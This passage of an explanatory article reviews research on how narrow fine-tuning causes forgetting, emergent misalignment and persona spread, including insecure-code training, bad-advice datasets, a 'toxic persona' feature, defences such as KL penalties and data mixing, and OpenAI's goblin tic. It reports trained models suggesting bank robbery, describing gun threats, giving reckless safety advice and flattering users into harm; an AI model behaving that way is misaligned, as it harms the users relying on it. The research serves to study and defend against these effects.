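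The model's scores on safety tests rose while its tool calling declined. It resisted 42% of attempts to make it break character before supervised fine-tuning and 74% afterwards, and the final student resisted 79%. Refusals of political topics rose from 82% to 97%, and refusals of sexual content from 95% to 98%. The training dialogues included attacks on the character, so the model had examples of how to resist them. The tests cover only requests made to a character, so they do not show whether the model would refuse, for example, a request for dangerous instructions outside the game.

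### Why concentrated data causes forgetting

KuaiRP trained for two epochs, so excessive repetition is unlikely to explain its loss of general skills. In the reasoning experiments of the previous section, many passes through a few examples lowered MMLU scores less than one pass through many examples. The content of the data must matter as well as the number of passes.

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that makes a game character's line more probable also slightly shifts the probabilities of tool calls and translations. In pretraining, other examples soon correct these side effects. A narrow dataset has no such examples, and because its batches are all similar, the side effects can add up in one direction. Mixing in general data restores some of the correction, which is why InstructGPT's training included pretraining text and CoSER's included Tülu 3, a general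 instruction dataset.

This account explains why narrow training does damage but does not predict how much. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes predicting the amount from the KL divergence between the original model and the tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. KuaiRP's second stage uses the same formula, with the teacher in place of the original model and the student in place of the tuned one. A developer can compute the divergence during training without testing the old skills.

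They began by observing that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use with both methods, using the same prompts and dozens of settings, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept their old scores almost unchanged, while the supervised models' scores fell considerably, most of all in mathematics.

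To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem that they could run many times. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even number counted as correct for an even digit. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothing it lost.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

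| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

The change in a model's outputs predicted forgetting much better than the change in its weights. Supervised and reinforcement-learning models fell on the same curve of forgetting against output change, so the training method seemed to matter only through how much it changed the outputs.

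In a further experiment that supports this, the team used the correct answers closest to the original network's output as labels, and supervised fine-tuning then caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" 0.3 and "7" 0.2. The closest fully correct answer drops "7" and keeps the other two in proportion, at 0.625 and 0.375. Labels that call every even digit "0" are just as correct but much further from the original output.

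Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the original because the model learns from its own answers. Training can only increase the likelihood of answers the model already gives fairly often, whereas supervised examples may contain text it would never have produced. Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, but this made no difference to forgetting. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot as little as the full method, and a method that penalised wrong answers written by another model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

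In the language models the relationship was looser, with an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), an independent check, reports a still weaker correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. It also found cases where a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. Its results agree that models forget less with reinforcement learning, and with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a reinforcement-learning run. The evidence is therefore stronger for the benefit of learning from text close to the model's own than for the exact link between forgetting and KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a large shift on a new task should disturb old ones, and that they have not tested the largest models.

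The theory fits most of what happened to KuaiRP. Supervised fine-tuning shifted Qwen3-8B towards Claude's writing and halved its tool-calling score. Reinforcement learning did no further harm, but it started from the damaged model, and nothing in the training encouraged it to recover the lost skill. The first stage of distillation started from the original model, used the student's own replies and did no measurable damage.

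The second stage is harder to explain. It taught the student facts that it would never have written, so the student's answers about the game must have moved far from the original model's, yet tool calling hardly changed. Perhaps this stage changed only a few names and facts, while supervised fine-tuning had changed the style of every reply. Gan and colleagues do not report how far each model moved from the original. Measuring this on the same game prompts would show whether total distance predicts the damage, or whether it also matters which tokens change.

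## Training on one kind of text that changes behaviour everywhere

KuaiRP's game dialogues damaged a skill that had little to do with the game. Narrow training data can also give a model new behaviour far outside the data's subject. Researchers have trained models only on poems, old bird names or faulty computer code, and then found changes in their answers on unrelated subjects.

### Poems and recipes that produce a general assistant

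In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on one task at a time. In the poetry set, every request reads "Write a poem called" followed by a title, and every answer is a poem. The other sets contain recipes, school mathematics problems, short Python programs and chess games. Each chess example pairs two players' ratings with the moves of their game.

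The team tried between 5 and 20 epochs for each set and kept the number that worked best on 56 separate requests. Each model then answered a wide range of everyday requests, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length and averaged over five training runs. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

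| Training set | Examples | Llama-2-7B: wins against LIMA model | OLMo-7B: wins against LIMA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA's answers without the requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

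Every set except chess produced a model that could answer general requests, though these models all lost most comparisons with the LIMA model. Llama-2's pretraining data may have included instruction examples, which would make the result less surprising. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, but its results were similar.

The trained format persisted mainly on requests that resembled the training set. The mathematics model used its dataset's special notation on similar word problems. On most other requests, the only trace was four hash signs and a number at the end of the answer, as in every solution in the dataset. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists it had trained on, but then explained the names. The chess model answered the same question with chess moves, as it did almost every request. Hewitt and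 colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of an answer very predictable.

Character-LLM left open how a model trained only on Beethoven scenes would answer a request that doesn't mention him. The results from the poetry model suggest that it might answer like an ordinary assistant, but those from the chess model show that training on sufficiently uniform text can make every answer resemble that text.

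### Three rules in place of training

For the last row of the table, a model was trained on LIMA's answers without the requests. This training could not have taught it which answer belongs to which request, yet it came close to the model trained on both.

The pretrained model could evidently already match answers to requests. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than the answer to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. A pretrained model may still not write the right answer because other text is more probable, such as a request for a cake recipe following a request for a tiramisu recipe.

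Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose that a very simple change in the output probabilities is enough to make a model follow instructions. To test this, they left Llama-2-7B untrained and adjusted its probabilities by hand. For a possible next token w after the text x, the new probability is:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(w\mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and r is a score from three rules:

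- The marker that ends an answer gains 15n/250 points once the answer is n tokens long.
- Fifteen tokens have a fixed bonus or penalty. "I" loses 5 points, for example, because the pretrained model often used it to begin an unnecessary refusal.
- Every token that already appears in the answer loses 1.5 points.

A penalty of 5 divides a token's relative probability by about 150. The first rule multiplies the end marker's relative probability by about 20 after 50 tokens and by about 400 after 100 tokens.

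With these rules, the untrained model won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA model, slightly more than it did after training on poems or mathematics. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third.

The experiment shows that a small change can be enough, but not that training on poems makes the same change. It also suggests that some of the single-task models' wins may come from avoiding loops rather than from giving better answers. The team used greedy decoding, which often makes pretrained models loop, and two of the three rules simply make the model stop and avoid repetition. Hyperfitting on fiction also reduced loops without teaching the model to answer anything. The team notes that only one of the three sample answers it prints from the rule-based model is really good.

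### Bird names from another century

Training on poetry brought out a general skill, but most of the poetic form did not carry over. In an experiment by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), an incidental property of the training text, its age, spread instead. They fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it then behaved as if it were in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a leading example of training that changes behaviour outside its own subject.

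Ye and colleagues also made their own datasets, of about 150 requests and answers each, that produce a 19th-century persona. They detected it with questions such as what year it is. They found the datasets by testing them on a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters), then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on each one. For 85% of the 19th-century datasets, the persona became significantly more common in all five models, so the effect does not depend on a peculiarity of one model.

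However, this effect is not always strong or reliable. Across the eight behaviours the team studied, the rates were often modest, and some datasets failed to produce their effect when the team repeated the training. Betley, Cocola and colleagues had observed similar failures.

Character-LLM needed far more material to deliberately make a model act as if it lived in the past, including protective scenes that taught its Beethoven character not to understand modern things. A list of bird names includes no such scenes and doesn't describe a person.

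A few consistent cues, such as bird names, may be enough to bring out the manner of a period, because pretraining may already supply much of what is needed. Such cues cannot teach a model about Beethoven's father, teachers or opinions, so a developer who wants the model to imitate a particular person still has to provide those facts.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-known case of this is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad answer makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that were not about code.

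How often it did so depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original team selected afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better guide to how widespread the change was.

A control model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. The insecure-code model also differed from a jailbroken model, which someone has tricked or trained into obeying harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an emergently misaligned model can refuse a direct request for harm and still volunteer harmful ideas elsewhere.

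Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same 6,000 questions. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, while training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

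These controls show that the wrongness of the answers mattered, not just their subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Any fine-tuning may weaken a model's earlier safety training, so an experiment needs a control model to show how much of the change comes from the bad content.

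Schreiber and Goldstein made that comparison for 12 open models, training each on insecure code and separately on secure code. They asked the models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

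Only two of the 12 models, both very large (235 and 671 billion parameters), became more misaligned than their controls in both training runs. Three more did so in one run. Training on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect than training on code and affected all 12 models. However, many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which are closer to medicine than to code.

The insecure-code training in the 12 open models lasted one epoch of 5,400 examples, or about 40 updates. A broad change in behaviour can therefore arise without the repeated passes over the data that LIMA and Character-LLM used.

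### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

Training a model on insecure code can also change its behaviour on other subjects because, as with KuaiRP's game dialogues, the training set contains nothing to preserve that behaviour. A model that gives bad answers everywhere fits the data as well as one that gives bad answers only about code.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that training tends to find the broad solution because it is easier to reach. For comparison, they obtained a narrow solution by adding a KL-divergence penalty, the kind that keeps a model's output close to the original. Zhang and colleagues report that this comparison showed the broad solution to be more efficient and more stable. Roughly, this means that it lowered the loss more for the size of the change, and worked better after slight disturbances to the weights.

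A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is:

$$s = u + d\,v$$

The weight u affects every request, while v affects only medical ones. The number d measures how strongly the model represents a request as medical, and is 0.3 for medical requests and 0 for all others. Both weights start at zero, and training on bad medical advice brings s to 1.

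| Solution | u | v | Size of the change, √(u² + v²) | s on medical requests | s on other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow only | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Found by training | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.92 |

Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on s, and u has more than three times the effect of v. Training therefore reaches a mostly broad solution, even though a fully narrow one exists. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data would make the solution narrower, because a high u would then raise the loss.

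Whether a real network contains something like u depends on what it learned in pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly as pretraining progressed. The paper conjectures that the internal connections that allow the behaviour to spread can suddenly break or recover during pretraining.

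Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the training data equally well but caused less misalignment elsewhere. They found no convincing example, and apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested with more questions. This agrees with the idea that the broad solution is easier to find than a narrow one, but the search varied only the learning-rate schedule. In most of their experiments, misalignment also grew as the training loss fell, so training longer for a closer fit may make it worse.

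The order in which models learn seems to support the opposite view. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and found that models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before they became detectably more misaligned than their controls. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided a detectable effect and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. They could not save checkpoints for GPT-4o, but lowering its learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

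If the broad solution is easier, it is odd that the model learns the narrow skill first. The broad change may start early but be too weak to show in the answers. Wang and colleagues found something similar when only 5% of the training data was bad. A feature inside the model linked to misalignment became clearly more active, although the answers still scored zero for misalignment. Nobody has reported the same measurement on Schreiber and Goldstein's early checkpoints, so this explanation remains a guess. Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared so early that no checkpoint kept 90% of the trained skill without it.

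### A kind of author or a few habits

A common explanation for these results is that the model learns what sort of author would write the training text. Pretraining includes the work of many kinds of writer, and a model that can tell them apart predicts their words better. In the language of probability:

$$P(\text{author}\mid\text{text})\propto P(\text{author})\,P(\text{text}\mid\text{author})$$

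Suppose a 19th-century author is initially a thousand times less likely than a modern one, but three times as likely to use each outdated bird name. If the names count as independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes the 19th-century author about 59 times as likely as the modern one. Such an author would also answer a question about the year differently. Fine-tuning can lower the loss on every example at once by making one kind of author more probable, although it does not carry out this calculation.

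Wang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for this view. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to find features that grew stronger after training on bad answers. The most influential one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. Training on obviously wrong advice also activated features for sarcasm and satire, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

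Misalignment was also easy to reverse. The insecure-code model's misalignment dropped to 0.1% after 35 updates, each on four examples of secure code, and to 0.5% after the same amount of training on correct health advice. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had mostly changed which existing behaviour the model used.

The simpler account is that training shifts a few output habits, as in the three-rule experiment. That may be enough for instruction following, since the pretrained model already ranks suitable answers above unsuitable ones. It explains the bank robbery less well. To give harmful answers about money, health and power, a model has to choose different content for each question, and fixed bonuses for certain words could not do that. A more abstract habit, such as preferring the harmful option, could, but that is close to a persona.

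*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the persona account. Models trained on one subject with answers from an evil, a flattering or a fabricating character each showed that character's trait on other subjects, although the evil trait was weaker than the other two.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against the view that models respond only to the character behind the text. Changing only the format of harmful training sets, for instance by turning medical advice into a programming exercise, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If that view were right, the format should matter much less.

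They also found that misalignment was stronger on questions whose internal representation was closer to the training data. Across four insecure-code models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75. When they instead told the original models to be evil in the system prompt, it averaged −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

The second comparison is weaker than the averages suggest, because the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. An explicit order to be evil also applies equally to every question, whereas training may only make a bad character more likely, and a question that resembles the training data could then bring it out more often. Li and colleagues have good evidence against a complete switch of character, which the original 6% rate already made implausible, but their results also fit a partial switch that depends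 on the question.

A test from the hyperfitting research could help to separate the two explanations of the bird-name result. In that research, giving a fixed bonus to the words that training had favoured did not reproduce the improvement. A similar test here would give a bonus to old-fashioned words in a model that had not been trained on the bird names. If that model sounded Victorian but still gave the right year, habits of vocabulary could not be the whole explanation.

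## Predicting how far a trained persona spreads to other subjects

The rate of emergent misalignment varied with the model, the training data and the questions, and researchers usually measured it only after training. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which a model shows a persona on the subject it was trained on often gives a fair estimate of the rate on another subject. Their method is also relevant to deliberate overfitting because it separates how strongly a model has learned a persona from how readily the persona spreads.

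### Two personas and five models

The team trained two personas, each on one subject at a time. The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice. In one training example, a beginner asks which skateboarding tricks to try first, and the persona recommends starting with flights of stairs, the bigger the better, and skipping protective gear. The flattering persona agrees with whatever the user believes. For instance, it assures a user that the best reply to a competitor's legal threat is to send over all the company's confidential information.

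| Persona | Training subject | Other subjects tested |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Medical advice or extreme sports | Cooking, cybersecurity, DIY, social advice, and the training subject not used |
| Flattering | Legal or medical advice | Finance, security, sports, and the training subject not used |

The five models were Qwen2.5 in two sizes (7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama-3 8B, OLMo-3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture from the others. A standard run was one epoch on 2,048 examples. The team varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² for every model. For Qwen2.5-14B, they also tried up to 6,144 examples, one to three epochs, batch sizes of 8 to 64 and several strengths of weight decay.

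They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and its rank determines how many. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, rank 1 adds 10,000 trainable weights and rank 256 adds about 2.6 million, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself.

An AI judge, Qwen3.6-27B, labelled each answer as showing the persona, not showing it, or being incoherent. The persona rate is the share of answers that show the persona. The team dropped any test in which a quarter or more of the answers were incoherent.

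### A straight line on a stretched scale

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the rates after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The probit, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate to the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33, so going from 90% to 99% counts for nearly as much as going from 50% to 90%. An exact 0% or 100% would become infinite, so they added 0.5 to the number of answers showing the persona and 1 to the total number of answers.

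On this scale, the rates from different training runs fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here p_in is the persona rate on the training subject, and p_out is the rate on another subject. The intercept α determines p_out when p_in is 50%, and the slope β determines how fast p_out rises with p_in.

The table below applies the formula with two slopes that the team measured between medical and DIY advice, 0.63 and 0.37, and an assumed intercept of −0.5 for both. At an in-domain rate of 90%, the steeper line gives −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31, which converts back to 62%.

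| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% | 64% |

With equal intercepts, the lower slope reduces spread only when the in-domain rate is above 50%. Below that, it increases it slightly.

The idea of such a line comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on one set of photographs and tested them on others collected differently. On one pair of test sets, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Stopping training early, changing the settings or using less data moved a classifier along the same line.

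However, this pattern does not always hold. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95%. A developer therefore has to check that accuracy on familiar and new data follows a line before relying on it.

For personas, the line fitted well. When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the five models, it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in all ten pairs of subjects for the unsafe persona and in all four pairs for flattery learned from legal advice. For the best-known pair, medical to DIY advice, it accounted for 97%.

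### Longer training and ordinary regularisation

Regularisation means restricting training so that a model overfits less. In Qwen2.5-14B, two forms of it, weight decay and LoRA, reduced a persona's spread to other subjects mainly by making the model learn the persona less well. Neither varying the weight decay nor replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA changed the slope by more than 0.13 for any pair of subjects.

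Mukherjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion about training duration. If it holds for longer runs, overfitting makes a persona stronger and spreads it further, but the relationship between strength and spread stays the same. Stopping earlier reduces the spread but also leaves the persona weaker.

There is less evidence for this than for the other settings, because the team trained for at most three epochs and did not report slopes separately by number of epochs. LIMA trained for 15 epochs and Character-LLM for 10. The wide range of learning rates partly compensates, since it produced anything from almost no learning to very strong learning, but a high learning rate is not the same as many passes through the same examples.

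The in-domain rate also becomes a poor guide to spread once a developer starts to overfit, because a few answers can noticeably change the prediction. Suppose a developer tests one answer to each of 256 questions, and the slope is 0.63 with the assumed intercept of −0.5. The formula predicts a rate of 81% on the other subject if 253 answers show the persona, and 91% if all 256 do. A difference of three answers could easily arise by chance, so testing the other subjects directly would be safer.

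In Schreiber and Goldstein's work on insecure code, models learned most of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. This seems to conflict with the line, but a line with a very low intercept can produce the same pattern. With a slope of 0.63 and an invented intercept of −3, the rate of misaligned answers on other subjects would be 0.1% when half the code was insecure, 1.4% at 90% and 6% at 99%. In that case, stopping training a little early would remove most of the spread while losing little of the trained skill.

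This explanation may be incomplete. Across their checkpoints, Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between progress on the coding task and misalignment (0.07 on average). The correlation with lower scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, was much stronger (0.62). After training on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task, which would correspond to a higher intercept. How much early stopping helps therefore seems to depend on how close the other subject is to the training data.

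### Penalties and added examples

Weight decay and LoRA limit how the weights can change, but neither directly controls what the model writes. Other methods do, and some of them seem to reduce spread by more than the line would predict. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful medical advice and compared several:

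- a KL-divergence penalty
- an "evil" pattern added to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights have less need to learn it
- a system prompt telling the model during training that it is evil, known as inoculation prompting
- ordinary, harmless requests and answers mixed into the training data, equal to 5% of its size

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
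|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Added "evil" activity | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| 5% random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The selected examples nearly eliminated the spread while the model learned the medical persona as well as before. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues took models that harmful training on other subjects had already misaligned. They looked for answers that these models predicted much less well than the original model did:

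$$s=\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{original}}+\varepsilon}$$

L is the average loss on the answer, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. The team kept the highest-scoring answers but excluded refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. The selected answers push training towards a narrower solution, as in the previous section's two-weight example.

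The KL penalty weakened the medical persona, but that alone cannot explain how far the general misalignment rate fell. Moving the model along a line with a slope of 0.63 would have lowered the rate from 19.8% to only about 13%, and even a slope of 1 would have left it at about 10%. The comparison is rough because Kaczér and colleagues used different questions and a stricter definition of misalignment, and each figure comes from a single run. Still, the finding that regularisation does not change the line holds for the methods Mukherjee and colleagues tried but does not extend to every method.

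The penalty can also block learning that a developer wants. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. Mixing in selected examples did not block this learning.

### Training only the last layers

Mukherjee and colleagues also changed the slope by training only three consecutive layers and freezing the rest. For unsafe advice, the slope from medical to DIY questions was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects when they pooled the models, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

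A lower slope does not guarantee less spread, because the intercept may also differ. The team therefore compared runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers gave the lower out-of-domain rate 63% of the time, with a median difference of only two percentage points. In the 376 comparisons where both models showed the persona in at least half of their in-domain answers, it gave the lower rate 94% of the time, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. The advantage therefore appears once the model has learned the persona well, as in the lower rows of the worked example.

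Few developers would train only the first three layers, so comparing with ordinary fine-tuning is more useful. For all ten pairs in Qwen2.5-14B, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the whole model. The median difference was 0.28, more than twice the largest effect of LoRA or weight decay. In some models, training only the first layers spread the persona more than full fine-tuning did. For OLMo, the slope from medical advice to extreme sports was 1.15 with the first layers, 0.82 with all layers and 0.69 with the last.

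Flattery, by contrast, was about as common on other subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They suggest that flattery generalises more easily. This agrees with *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, where a flattering character carried over to other subjects more strongly than an evil one.

The form of the questions may also contribute to the spread. In the published flattery examples, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief. If the tests follow the same pattern and change only the topic, the model can reuse the response it learned in training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment transfers more strongly to prompts that share the training data's task than to prompts that share its subject.

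Training the last layers may restrict useful generalisation as well. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Training later layers again gave lower slopes. This test used harmless data and compared the model's answers with reference answers, so the effect of depth doesn't depend on harmful data or on an AI judge.

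In the hyperfitting experiments, training only the last five layers was often enough to reduce repetition. A developer could perhaps overfit a persona's style in the last layers while limiting its spread to other subjects, but neither group tested this combination.

### Steering the same persona

It is unclear why the last layers should matter. One possibility is that the internal features behind broadly unsafe behaviour are easier to change in earlier layers. Mukherjee and colleagues explored this with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights.

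They took a Qwen2.5-14B model already trained on unsafe medical advice and recorded its average activity on unsafe and on safe answers. The difference between these averages gives a direction v for each layer. They then added it to the activity h of the original model, one layer at a time, with strength λ:

$$h' = h+\lambda v$$

Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, while steering the earliest or latest layers produced few. The slope between subjects showed no consistent trend with depth, although it was hard to measure in layers where steering had little effect. So the layers where steering most easily brings out a persona are not simply the ones where training makes it spread most. The cause of the depth effect is still unknown.

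### How accurate the predictions are

A line that fits five models well may still predict a sixth poorly. To test this, the team fitted each line on four models and predicted the rates of the remaining one. A held-out R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line does no better than always guessing the left-out model's average rate.

| | Unsafe persona | Flattering persona |
|---|---|---|
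| Median held-out R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median error in predicted rates | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

The typical error was about ten percentage points for both personas, even though their R² values differ considerably. R² compares the error with how much the rates vary, so a similar error gives a lower R² where the rates vary less. A ten-point error is small enough to predict whether a persona will be common or rare on another subject, but too large to guarantee that it will almost never appear.

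OLMo was the clearest exception. Its slope from extreme sports to medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. Its unsafe answers about cooking after training on extreme sports were also hard to predict, with an R² of −6.81 and an error of 14 points. A developer working with a new model should therefore fit a line to a few runs of that model.

The line may also be different for larger models, since the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models of up to 671 billion parameters on reckless medical advice, and misalignment increased strongly with size (a correlation of 0.90). The larger models would therefore lie on a higher line than the small ones, unless they also learned the medical task better.

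The choice of AI judge affects the rates more than the slopes. Mukherjee and colleagues re-marked 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY using GPT-4o and the stricter instructions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Their own judge had classified 25.4% of the answers as unsafe, while 4.3% were marked as misaligned under the stricter instructions. Most of the answers they had counted as unsafe were therefore careless rather than malicious. With either judge, the slope from medical to DIY advice was between 0.56 and 0.70 under full fine-tuning, and training the last layers lowered it.

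The line also cannot identify which questions within a subject will bring out the persona. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on a question before harmful fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers became afterwards.

### Harmless characters

Mukherjee and colleagues did not test harmless characters such as Beethoven or a cheerful tutor. Some form of the line probably holds for them too, since it appears in areas as different as image recognition, question answering, unsafe advice and flattery. The slope is harder to guess. A cheerful or old-fashioned manner can fit an answer on any subject, so it may spread almost one for one, as flattery did. A habit tied to the format of the training text may hardly spread. The model trained on poetry, for example, answered most other requests in prose.

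If a persona's manner behaves like flattery, training only the last layers would do little to contain it. Mixing ordinary answers into the training data looks more promising, because they give the model examples of when to drop the persona, but Kaczér and colleagues tested this only against harmful behaviour.

Most developers also want a character to appear on every subject when a user asks for it, and only then. That depends on the instructions, whereas the line describes a change of subject. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) notes that behaviour trained under one system prompt can leak broadly into other contexts, and that describing the trait in the training prompt can make it appear less elsewhere. A low persona rate on other subjects would therefore not guarantee that a character appears only under its own system prompt.

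## OpenAI's goblins: a style trained for one personality that reached the others

Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models to write in a playful, geeky way when users selected it. That training also encouraged metaphors about goblins, which then appeared in conversations with users who had not selected the personality. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026). Here the trait spread from one system prompt to others, rather than from one subject to another as in the previous section.

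### How OpenAI found the cause

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

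Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

Even without special training, the Nerdy system prompt could explain part of this. It instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language, which encourages whimsical metaphors.

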